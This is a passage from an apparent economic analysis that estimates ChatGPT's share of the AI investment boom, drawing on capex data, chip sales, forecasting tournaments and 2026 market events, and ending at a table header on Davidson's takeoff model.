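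ChatGPT's effect is the difference between what companies spent and what they would have spent if OpenAI had never released it. Nvidia would still have sold the H100, and GPT-4 would still have existed, because OpenAI finished training it in August 2022.

### Rival causes

The table shows how ignoring each rival cause would distort the estimate of ChatGPT's share.

| Rival cause | Where it matters most | Error in ChatGPT's apparent share |
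|---|---|---|
| Launch of the H100, late 2022 | Chip sales in early 2023 | Too high |
| Release of GPT-4, March 2023 | Everything from mid-2023 | Too high |
| Technology downturn of 2022 and the recovery from it | Capex | Too low in 2023, too high from 2024 |
| Chinese buying ahead of US export controls | Chip sales in 2023 | Too high up to the third quarter, too low in the fourth |
| Ordinary cloud growth | Capex | Too high if it sped up, too low if it slowed |
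| Plans for larger models from before the launch | Training runs up to 2024 | Too high |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and 32,000 in the fourth. The H100's better value for money explains only a small part of the 2023 growth in computing power, though some buyers may also have spent more because the chip was much faster.

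Of the other possible causes, GPT-4 is the hardest to separate from ChatGPT because it was released only 15 weeks later, which leaves barely one quarterly capex figure between the two releases. Their effects also overlap, since OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT, and GPT-4 would probably have made less of an impression without the audience ChatGPT had built. Some of the spending may not have happened without both releases, in which case there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

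Because of the downturn, capex growth understates ChatGPT's effect in 2023 and overstates it in 2024. Companies were cutting costs in late 2022, which held down their 2023 capex even though they were already buying more AI chips. Part of the growth in 2024 was budgets returning to normal.

Ordinary cloud growth is hard to remove from the totals because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) points out, hyperscaler capex includes spending unrelated to AI, and the companies increasingly lease capacity. The old path of 28% growth a year already allows for cloud growth at its earlier pace. But if non-AI spending fell by around 16% in 2023, as the rough calculation from Nvidia's revenue suggested, that allowance is too large and AI spending rose by more than the totals show.

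### Large companies outside AI

Most other companies hardly raised their investment during the boom, which is evidence against low interest rates or general optimism as the cause. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the five hyperscalers' capex at $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, slightly lower than Vanguard's series because it uses fiscal years for Microsoft and Oracle. The five companies' share of all US private fixed investment rose from 3.3% to 7.1%. The remaining investment, which includes housing, rose from about $4.5 trillion to $5.0 trillion, only 10% in three years before adjusting for inflation. These shares are approximate because the five companies also build outside the United States.

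Construction spending shows the same split. *Data center investment moves macro needle* (Panday and Gruenwald) reports that US spending on data-centre construction in 2025 was almost four times its 2021 level, while spending on other structures was essentially flat.

They also built a counterfactual for the whole economy by extending the 2011–2022 trend in business spending on data centres, power construction, computer equipment, software and research. They estimate that US GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5 percentage points larger than it would have been if that spending had followed the trend.

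Panday and Gruenwald name both ChatGPT and the CHIPS and Science Act as reasons why 2022 was a turning point. The August 2022 law subsidises chip factories in the United States. It greatly complicates the national figures, since spending on factories for computers and electronics now exceeds spending on all other kinds of factory combined. It matters much less for the hyperscalers' capex, because they build data centres rather than chip factories.

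A difference-in-differences calculation would use the other S&P 500 companies as a control group and assume that, without ChatGPT, the five hyperscalers' capex would have grown at the same rate. The other companies' capex grew about 8% a year from 2020 to 2025, based on S&P Global's data on shares of the index's capex. If the hyperscalers' capex had grown at that rate from 2022, it would have been about $203 billion in 2025. It was $416 billion, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT is $213 billion. Comparing the hyperscalers with their own earlier trend gives an estimate of only $82 billion.

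The smaller number is more believable. Difference-in-differences only works if the two groups would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT, and hyperscaler capex was already growing 28% a year before the launch. The other companies also faced problems, such as higher borrowing costs and tariff uncertainty, that mattered less to cash-rich technology companies. And some companies in the comparison group, such as power companies, invested more because of the AI boom.

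Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reports a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that subtracts data centres from GDP. Such figures don't tell us what would have happened if nobody had built the data centres, because some of the money and workers would have gone elsewhere.

### Chinese buyers

Chinese cloud companies look like a better control group, since they are in the same business as the American ones. They learned of ChatGPT at the same time but could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, and they raised their capital spending later.

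Sales of Nvidia's China-only chips give a rough picture of Chinese demand. The United States banned exports of the A800 and H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's peak speed. The table compares these three chips with the H100 and H200, using Epoch AI's estimates of sales by model and its fixed prices.

| | 2023 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
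| Spending on Nvidia's chips for China | $4.6 billion | $11.6 billion | 2.5× |
| Computing power of those chips (H100e) | 146,000 | 144,000 | 1.0× |
| Spending on H100s and H200s | $22 billion | $67 billion | 3.0× |
| Computing power of H100s and H200s (H100e) | 889,000 | 2,672,000 | 3.0× |

Chinese buyers increased their spending on Nvidia's chips almost as fast as buyers elsewhere but got no more computing power for it. They also bought domestic chips, mainly from Huawei, which are not in the table.

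Chinese companies are therefore not a clean control for ChatGPT. A control group should be unaffected by the event but otherwise similar, and these companies knew about ChatGPT but couldn't get the best chips. The comparison mostly measures the effect of the export controls. It does suggest that demand for AI chips rose in both countries, as one would expect if a worldwide event like ChatGPT was partly responsible, but GPT-4 was also a worldwide event and could explain the same rise.

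The same data limit how much stockpiling could have contributed to the 2023 surge. Sales of the China-only chips grew 7.4×, from about 9,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 66,000 in the third quarter of 2023, while sales of Nvidia's other AI chips grew 4.1×. Sales of the China-only chips then fell to 23,000 H100e in the fourth quarter. Some of these purchases must have been stockpiling, but the chips supplied only 13% of the computing power Nvidia sold that year. Excluding them, Nvidia's sales grew 6.3× from the end of 2022 to the end of 2023, instead of 5.8×, because the ban cut Chinese sales just as sales of the other chips were peaking. Stockpiling may have made the surge start earlier, but it doesn't explain the surge's size at the end of the year. Smuggled chips and those bought through other countries could raise China's share somewhat.

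### Studies that use the launch as a shock

Economists have used ChatGPT's release as a natural experiment in several other settings. The most informative study for timing is *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023). They scored American listed companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect, based on each company's mix of occupations. They then built a portfolio with long positions in the most exposed companies and short positions in the least exposed.

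This portfolio earned 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. An earlier version of the paper by Eisfeldt and colleagues put the extra return at 0.4% a day, or about 4% over ten trading days. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *They're Calling It the AI Bull Market*, portfolios based on the paper's measure outperformed by 9% in the first four months.

The two-week window ends in mid-December 2022, long before GPT-4's release, so it isolates ChatGPT's effect much better than quarterly capex. The four-month window includes GPT-4's release. If the two figures are comparable, more than half of the gain came before GPT-4 was public.

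ChatGPT was therefore news even to investors who knew about earlier language models. But the study provides little evidence about data centres. The portfolio measures expected profits from replacing or assisting workers, which Eisfeldt and colleagues found to be distinct from the effect of selling AI products. A bank's shares could rise because investors expected it to need fewer clerks, even if nobody ordered more chips.

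Other studies compare more and less exposed groups. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares small areas of China and finds that new firms surged after ChatGPT's release in areas where AI skills were more common. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) compares American banks that mentioned generative AI in their regulatory filings with banks that never did. It calls ChatGPT's release a "plausibly exogenous shock" but dates the shock to the first quarter of 2023, partly because GPT-4 came out that March, so its results cannot separate the effects of the two releases. Banks also chose whether to mention AI, so those that did may have differed from the rest in many ways.

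No such comparison is possible for the hyperscalers because there are only five and all are heavily exposed. Microsoft, which has the closest ties to OpenAI, was also already expanding for its own reasons.

### Forecasts from before the launch

Forecasts made just before ChatGPT's release are another way to estimate what would have happened without it. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts to predict future risks and technologies. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, 30 days before ChatGPT's release.

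One question asked how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median answer of $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. The question *Most expensive AI training run by year* on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, resolved at $178 million for the earliest year it covered. The next table uses that figure as the 2024 outcome and adds two forecasts for 2025 that also relied on information from before ChatGPT's launch. The 2025 outcome is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

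| Forecast | For the end of | Cost of the largest run ($ million) | Outcome ($ million) | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2024 | 35 | 178 | 5.1 |
| XPT experts, 2022 | 2024 | 60 | 178 | 3.0 |
| Epoch AI, data up to July 2022 | 2025 | 380 | 500 | 1.3 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2025 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 |

The recorded outcome for 2024 may be too low. GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $390 million to train, and OpenAI must have done much of that training in 2024, since it released the model in February 2025. With GPT-4.5 included, the superforecasters' forecast would be off by a factor of 11.

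OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 at an estimated cost of $40 million, which already exceeded the XPT superforecasters' median for the end of 2024. The tournament stayed open for another two months, but the superforecasters had no way of knowing that their median was too low. Hadshar found it striking that some of the tournament's forecasts were inaccurate by 2023, even though participants made them later than Cotra made hers and for an earlier date. Treating the whole gap between the XPT forecasts and the outcome as ChatGPT's effect would therefore be a mistake. It would give ChatGPT about 80% of the credit for the rise on the superforecasters' median and two-thirds on the experts'.

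The forecasters made reasonable inferences, but the public information they relied on was out of date. One team wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Another pointed to "serious belt-tightening" at Meta and Google. Some expected a shortage of training data to keep models small, and one team thought GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from earlier that year.

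The tournament did not ask directly about training compute. It did ask about hardware prices, and the superforecasters' median converts to about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Multiplying the two medians gives:

$35 million × 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Gemini Ultra, the largest known model at the end of 2024, used about twice as much compute as the superforecasters' median forecasts of spending and computation per dollar imply. Their forecasts were much closer on compute than on spending because two errors partly cancelled out. They expected too little spending, but they also expected each dollar to buy more than twice as much computation as it did. Gemini Ultra's compute divided by the $178 million outcome is about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The product of two medians isn't exactly a median forecast, but a factor of two is well within the uncertainty of both the forecast and the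 estimate for Gemini Ultra.

Superforecasters' longer-term forecasts were further off. Hadshar's comparison implies that they expected spending on the largest training run to grow about 6–11% a year from 2024 to 2050, but that spending tripled each year from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives more reason not to use the tournament as the counterfactual. When the paper appeared, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Neither individual forecasters nor the group medians did better than a rule that extended the current trend.

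Extending the trend worked better for training costs too. Epoch AI's forecast was about a quarter too low and Cotra's was twice the actual cost, and neither took ChatGPT into account. Someone who expected the old trend to continue in 2022 could have predicted a training run costing several hundred million dollars in 2025 without anticipating ChatGPT.

Meta's guidance provides a small test of the same kind for capex. The company spent about $7 billion less in 2023 than it had forecast three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Using that forecast as the counterfactual would imply that ChatGPT reduced Meta's capex. That may be true for 2023, because of the data-centre redesign, but it is obviously not the long-run effect. Stock analysts' forecasts from autumn 2022 for the five companies' capex in 2024 and 2025 would be a stronger test than one company's guidance for one year.

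### Forecasts made during the wave

Once the boom was under way, some people overestimated how much growth had sped up. One forecaster guessed in 2024 that investment in the largest training runs had grown 2.8× a year before ChatGPT and 10× a year since. The forecaster got the 10× figure by expecting GPT-5 to use ten times as many chips as GPT-4.

If training costs had grown 10× a year from GPT-4's $40 million, a training run would have cost about $8.4 billion by the time Grok 4 was released in July 2025. At 2.8× a year, it would have cost about $440 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $500 million, so growth after ChatGPT was close to the supposed pre-ChatGPT rate of 2.8× a year.

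Part of the error came from overlooking the time between models. GPT-5 came out 2.4 years after GPT-4, so even a tenfold increase in chips would have meant growth of only 2.6× a year. In fact, GPT-5's training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. Other parts of the chain grew quickly, but none grew 10× a year. Spending on Nvidia's AI chips grew 4.6× during 2023, the fastest year, and OpenAI's computing budget grew about 3.4× a year from 2022 to 2025.

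Metaculus forecasters did better. Their median for the year that resolved at $178 million was $128 million, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from $60 million to $214 million. By then they could use GPT-4 estimates that the XPT participants did not have.

Capex, by contrast, grew more than forecast. According to GSFM, the three largest hyperscalers forecast a 27% increase in their spending for 2025. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft together raised it by 60%. If companies could not predict their budgets a year ahead, it is hard to believe that a reaction to ChatGPT in late 2022 had fixed those budgets.

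Revenue helps explain the surprise. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies were already at $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. However, Todd thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

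These forecasters all knew about ChatGPT, and most still underestimated revenue. Part of the capex in 2026 must therefore be a response to what companies learned later, especially how much customers would pay. ChatGPT may have contributed to those later results too, since it built the market, but its release did not make them inevitable.

### A range for ChatGPT's share

Without ChatGPT the boom would probably have started later. GPT-4 was ready and Microsoft had a use for it in Bing, so some other product would have shown the public what language models could do. We can therefore roughly estimate ChatGPT's effect by delaying the actual path of capex by some number of months and seeing how much of the excess disappears.

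The five companies' capex grew about 72% a year from 2023 to the 2026 forecast of $777 billion, which is $350 billion above the old 28% path. If the boom had run *m* months late, the 2026 total would have been:

777 ÷ 1.72^(*m*/12)

| Lasting delay without ChatGPT | 2026 capex ($ billion) | ChatGPT's share of the excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 743 | 10% |
| 3 months | 679 | 28% |
| 6 months | 592 | 53% |
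| 12 months | 452 | 93% |

Without ChatGPT, a lasting delay in investment of one to six months seems most plausible, which would make ChatGPT responsible for roughly a tenth to a half of the excess capex in 2026. The first decisions might have come more than six months later, but companies could have caught up after seeing GPT-4 and later models. Shortages of packaging, memory and power would have limited how fast they could catch up, though, because suppliers add capacity only after they see demand. Early orders in 2023 therefore probably made some of the later growth possible.

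These percentages depend on the baseline. With the 32% growth of 2015–20 as the old path, the excess is smaller and the same delays give ChatGPT a share of 11–62%. With the 17% growth of 2020–23, the share is 6–35%. The calculation also assumes that without ChatGPT the boom would have started later but been just as strong. If ChatGPT's popularity made investors permanently more willing to fund AI, its share could be well above half.

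ChatGPT's share of the 2023 jump in chip sales was probably larger, since later events had less time to affect sales. Nvidia sold about 450,000 H100e in the last quarter of that year, some 168,000 more than if sales had grown steadily by 2.5× a year from mid-2022. Delaying Nvidia's sales by one month removes about a fifth of that excess, three months removes almost two-thirds, and six months removes all of it. These shares probably overstate ChatGPT's effect, because the calculation also delays sales that came from the H100's launch, which would have happened without ChatGPT.

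In 2025, the cost of the record training run was in line with projections made before ChatGPT's launch, so there was no excess to attribute to ChatGPT or other causes. ChatGPT may still have helped to raise the money for the run.

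## Has spending kept responding to results?

Capex has risen every year since 2023, but few later results clearly affected it. OpenAI's first reasoning model and DeepSeek's R1 had no visible effect on the hyperscalers' plans. When revenue from coding agents grew rapidly in 2026, the companies raised their budgets within one or two quarters, though higher component prices explain part of the increase.

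### Spending plans before and after three results

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Six weeks earlier, Meta had told investors to expect significant growth in capex in 2025, and it repeated that forecast in October. It gave its first figure for 2025, $60–65 billion, on 24 January 2025. Meta had therefore decided to spend more before o1 was released, although o1 may have influenced the size of the increase.

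The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests at a low reported training cost, and investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January. Two days later Meta confirmed its plan for $60–65 billion of capital spending in 2025, and on 4 February Alphabet announced a plan for $75 billion, 43% more than it had spent in 2024. Both companies raised their plans during the year. Meta spent $72 billion and Alphabet about $91 billion.

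R1 is an awkward test because it could have raised or lowered spending. Cheaper reasoning uses fewer chips for each task, but it can also attract many more tasks.

Based on the yearly totals in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, the five companies would have spent $377 billion in 2025 if they had repeated their 2024 growth rate. They spent $416 billion, or 10% more. That gap is a rough estimate of the combined effect of everything new in 2025, including o1 and R1. The baseline is high because 2024 growth included a rebound from the 2023 dip, but even allowing for that, the combined effect is small.

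Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, had a more visible effect. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the biggest catalyst for the company's growth. Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in February 2026, and Anthropic's total revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters.

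Forecasts from before that rise were much too low. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025), forecasters expected the five hyperscalers to spend just over $600 billion in 2026. The companies' October guidance points to nearly $800 billion. Company plans moved less than outside forecasts. For Amazon, Google and Meta, which all gave guidance in January, the midpoints in Fitzgerald's table rose 11%, from a total of $505 billion then to $560 billion in October. Most of the increase came with the April and July results, two to five months after Claude Code passed $2.5 billion.

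Part of the increase reflects higher component prices, but FactSet notes that analysts have also repeatedly pushed back the date when they expect capex growth to peak because models and agents have become more capable. An 11% revision within a year is probably close to the most that new demand could have caused, because companies cannot quickly get more chips and buildings than they have already ordered.

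### Three rules of spending

Companies might set their budgets in several ways, and three simple rules make different predictions about how they react to a surprise.

| Rule | This year's spending | After a surprisingly good result |
|---|---|---|
| Spend ahead | A multiple of the revenue expected in a year or two | Plans rise at once, before revenue does |
| Catch up | Last year's spending plus part of the gap to a target | Spending rises after revenue and keeps rising for a while if revenue stalls |
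| Steady growth | Last year's spending times a fixed factor | Nothing changes |

The catch-up rule can be written as:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + λ(*kR*ₜ₋₁ − *S*ₜ₋₁)

Here *S* is yearly spending and *R* is annualised revenue at the end of the year. The spending target is *k* times last year's revenue, and λ is the share of the gap between spending and the target that the company closes in one year. At λ = 1 the company reaches the target within the year, and at λ = 0 it never reacts. The target could also depend on what models can do, in which case a result like o1 would raise spending before it brought in any revenue.

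The table applies λ = 0.5 and *k* = 4.25 to OpenAI's revenue and compute spending. The company's 2026 compute commitment, about $50 billion, is Epoch AI's figure. The last row is hypothetical and assumes that revenue stops growing at $25 billion, a level OpenAI had already passed by February 2026.

| Year | Last year's spending ($ billion) | Last year's revenue ($ billion) | Target ($ billion) | Predicted spending ($ billion) | Actual or planned ($ billion) |
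|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 6.8 | 6 | 25.5 | 16.2 | 16.3 |
| 2026 | 16.3 | 20 | 85 | 50.7 | 50 |
| 2027, revenue stalls | 50 | 25 | 106 | 78 | |

In the last row, spending rises 56% in a year when revenue doesn't grow, because the company is still catching up with earlier growth.

The close fit for 2025 and 2026 is not evidence for the rule, since I chose two constants to match two outcomes.

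Setting λ = 1 and *k* = 2.6 gives nearly as good predictions, $15.6 billion and $52 billion. OpenAI's revenue and spending both roughly tripled each year, and the three rules produce almost the same numbers when everything grows by a steady factor.

The value of *k* also depends partly, if implicitly, on forecasts, because a company cannot aim to spend four times its revenue on compute unless somebody expects that revenue to grow. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, so its investors were paying for growth that had not happened yet.

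Anthropic is a clearer case of spending ahead of revenue. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. By May 2026 that figure had passed $47 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan and finds that lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before revenue rose sharply.

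The lenders did want protection. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the $34.5 billion for Google's TPU systems, covering part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the backed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without backing pays 8.5%. Lenders also release the money slowly, in about 16 stages as equipment arrives. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027, some 20 months after the announcement.

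Assuming steady growth has been the best way to forecast the hyperscalers' total spending since 2023. Epoch AI's extrapolation of about 70% growth a year gave $770 billion for 2026, far closer to current guidance than the forecasts of December 2025. A constant growth rate can describe a boom that is already under way, but it cannot explain why growth rose from 28% a year before ChatGPT to about 70% after 2023, or predict when a boom will start or stop.

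### Revenue and computing power

OpenAI's annualised revenue has grown about as fast as its power capacity, at about $10 billion per gigawatt, but more slowly than its computing power measured in H100 equivalents (H100e).

| End of year | OpenAI's annualised revenue ($ billion) | Power (GW) | Thousand H100e | Revenue per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 0.2 | 103 | $19,000 |
| 2024 | 6 | 0.6 | 386 | $16,000 |
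| 2025 | 20 | 1.9 | 1,743 | $11,000 |

Anthropic's quarterly accounts show revenue and compute diverging. The next table combines figures from its stock-market filing with the half-year compute bill and Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2026. The filing figures are as reported by Parekh (2026) in *AI* and Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute cost ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
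|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.4 | 0.9 | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.8 | 1.4 | $0.56 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.3 | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.10 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.8 | almost 10 | about $1.70 |

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 2.5× and its compute cost grew 1.7×. In the third quarter, revenue grew 1.45× and compute cost grew almost 1.8×. Compute spending appears to be catching up with revenue after a lag of one quarter, which is possible when a company can rent chips that are already running. If Anthropic paid SpaceX the full rent of $1.25 billion a month throughout the third quarter but little in the second, that deal would explain most of the third-quarter increase in compute cost. Forlini reports that Anthropic's SpaceX agreements from May to October give it access to as much as $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

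So Anthropic raised money ahead of its revenue and then rented more once the revenue arrived. Both rules describe part of what it did.

None of this establishes whether compute drives revenue or revenue drives compute. A developer without enough chips has to turn customers away. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes paying Anthropic customers facing usage limits and outages, so more chips would probably have brought in more revenue. But revenue also pays for chips and makes lenders more willing to finance more of them. A better model can raise both revenue and compute, since it attracts customers and makes a larger investment look safer.

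Looking at which came first doesn't help much either, because developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, says in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company* (2026) that small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound, so the range of possible demand one to two years ahead is very wide. If Rao orders chips because he expects sales, the spending comes first even though the expected sales caused it.

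An unplanned change in supply would be better evidence, and Microsoft had one in the third quarter of 2026, when outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Revenue at Azure, its cloud business, still grew 48% from a year earlier, up from 43% in the previous quarter, though it might have grown faster without this modest delay. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

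### Capex overtakes cash flow

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that their combined capex would exceed that cash flow around the third quarter of the year. The projection extended trends from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, when cash capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date moved the crossing to between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonal variation delayed it by about a quarter.

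The five companies' capex overtook their operating cash flow when it was projected to. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $556.9 billion on capex and took in $542.9 billion of operating cash flow, according to Ehsan (2026), *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*. Capex had never before exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, the companies had a surplus of $143.5 billion.

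Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. The table compares Epoch AI's projected crossing dates with third-quarter figures from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

| Company | Projected crossing | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | Q1 2027 | −9.1 |
| Meta | Q3 2027 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | Q3 2028 | +18.6 |

Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative well before the projected dates. A single quarter doesn't establish a trend, and Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion European fine and the cost of building up TPU inventory. But 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026) reports that the four companies' cash capex grew 108% from a year earlier in the third quarter, while their operating cash flow grew only 10.4%.

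A company with negative free cash flow can keep building only if someone else agrees to fund it. If capex and cash flow start out equal, and capex grows 70% a year while cash flow grows 23%, outside money has to cover 28% of capex after one year and 48% after two. The companies have already freed up cash the easy way, by cutting share buybacks from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same months of 2026, so they have little left to cut.

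Investors were still willing to provide large sums in the first half of the year. By 10 June the five companies had raised $255 billion in debt and equity, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). FactSet found that new debt rose from 9% of capex in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the year to mid-2026. In July the credit-rating agency S&P downgraded Oracle to one notch above speculative grade.

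Physical supply also limits spending. Because of the late deliveries, Microsoft spent $45 billion in the third quarter instead of the roughly $50 billion it had planned, and it cut its expected total for 2026 to $170 billion. It still expected to spend more than $50 billion in the fourth quarter. A forecaster who saw only the lower total could mistake the cut for caution.

### The autumn 2026 fall in AI shares

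Investors became less patient in October. Phillips (2026) reports in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta's shares fell 7% after it raised the low end of its capex guidance and declined to give a figure for 2027. A week later Alphabet's shares fell almost 13%, their largest one-day fall ever, though its earnings had also missed forecasts and growth in its search business had slowed. Shares in Microsoft, also a large spender, rose about 4% in late trading after its results.

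A broader fall followed on 5 November, two days after American voters backed limits on data centres. The S&P 500 lost 4.4%, and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a drop of at least 10% from its peak (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites worries about financing, construction delays and the returns on AI spending. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028. Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) shows that stocks were still falling on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's record stock-market listing.

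The hyperscalers had not cut their plans when they reported in October. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon each signalled that they would keep spending on data centres and chips even as investors grew nervous. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. But all these statements came before 5 November, and the companies normally update their guidance with their next quarterly results, early in 2027. Their October plans therefore do not show how they will react to the larger fall.

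### Does spending fall as readily as it rises?

Earlier bad news had mixed effects. The cuts at Amazon and Meta in 2023 show that large companies can reduce capex fairly quickly, but the five-company total barely fell and was growing fast again a year later. The R1 scare did not reduce spending.

The catch-up equation works the same way for good and bad news, but it still predicts slow cuts after rapid growth. Suppose OpenAI's annualised revenue fell 60%, from $25 billion to $10 billion, while it was spending $50 billion a year on compute. The target would drop to $42.5 billion, but spending would fall only 8%, to about $46 billion.

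Contracts also make spending slower to cut. Tully counts $630 billion of compute agreements in Anthropic's filing. Of that, 70% is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay about $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Other counts of its commitments range from $542 billion to about $800 billion, depending on which agreements they include. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not started, according to Fitzgerald. The purchase commitments alone equal more than four years of Alphabet's capex at the 2026 rate, though they also cover energy and inventory.

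A growing share of capex also goes to equipment that wears out. FactSet expects processors and servers to make up about 60% of capex in 2026, up from 43% in 2022, and argues that the need to replace them will make spending harder to wind down. That is true for a company that wants to keep its capacity, but one that no longer needs it can shrink within a few years by not replacing old servers, which it could not do with a building.

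Spending could fall much faster at companies that depend on new loans. On 5 November, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record. Shares in Cipher, which is developing one of the five sites for Anthropic's $50 billion plan, fell more than 14%. Lenders had already funded construction at all five sites, so the fall does not directly threaten those projects, but the next developer may have to pay more for a loan or wait to get one.

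S&P Global finds that past investment cycles usually turned when the return on the next project no longer exceeded the cost of financing it. Higher borrowing costs can bring that point closer even if AI revenue keeps growing. In forecasts Vanguard collected in July, analysts did not expect a sharp fall in spending. They expected the five companies to spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030.

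## Could a rush of money cause a sudden jump in training compute?

A striking AI result could make training compute jump in two ways. Companies could spend far more on new chips and data centres, or a developer could put chips it already has into one very large run. After ChatGPT, companies spent on new chips and data centres on a huge scale, but developers hardly used existing chips for such a run. The episode partly tests arguments that forecasters made before it or in its first months.

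### Davidson's wake-up

In Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, governments and large companies at some point "wake up" to AI's economic and strategic value and start investing as fast as they can. In the simulation this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. Davidson (2023) notes in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* that he did not model investors' incentives, so the simulation just switches to faster growth. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, he calls the growth rates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

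Davidson splits the cost of the largest training run into two factors:

spending on the largest run = world spending on computing power × the largest run's share

He guesses that after the wake-up, world spending grows at 22% a year, based on chipmakers' revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory and munitions production in the Second World War, and that the largest run's share grows at 75%. These are continuous rates, so they add to 97%, and spending on the largest run grows by a factor of e^0.97, or 2.6×, a year. The share stops rising once the largest run uses about 10% of the world's yearly computing power, for example 30% of all chips for four months. After that, spending on the largest run grows only as fast as world spending, about 1.25× a year.

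Davidson's summary says the share grows about 3× a year but gives the rate as 72%, which is only 2.1×. The full report is also inconsistent, because its main text suggests a tenfold rise every two years, or about 3× a year. The table shows both versions, assuming that computation per dollar keeps growing at 25%, the recent rate Davidson reports. The first row uses his expectation that the cost of the largest run would rise about 400-fold from 2022 to 2030. The last two rows are the estimates for actual record models.

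| Yearly growth | Spending on the largest run | Computation per dollar | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
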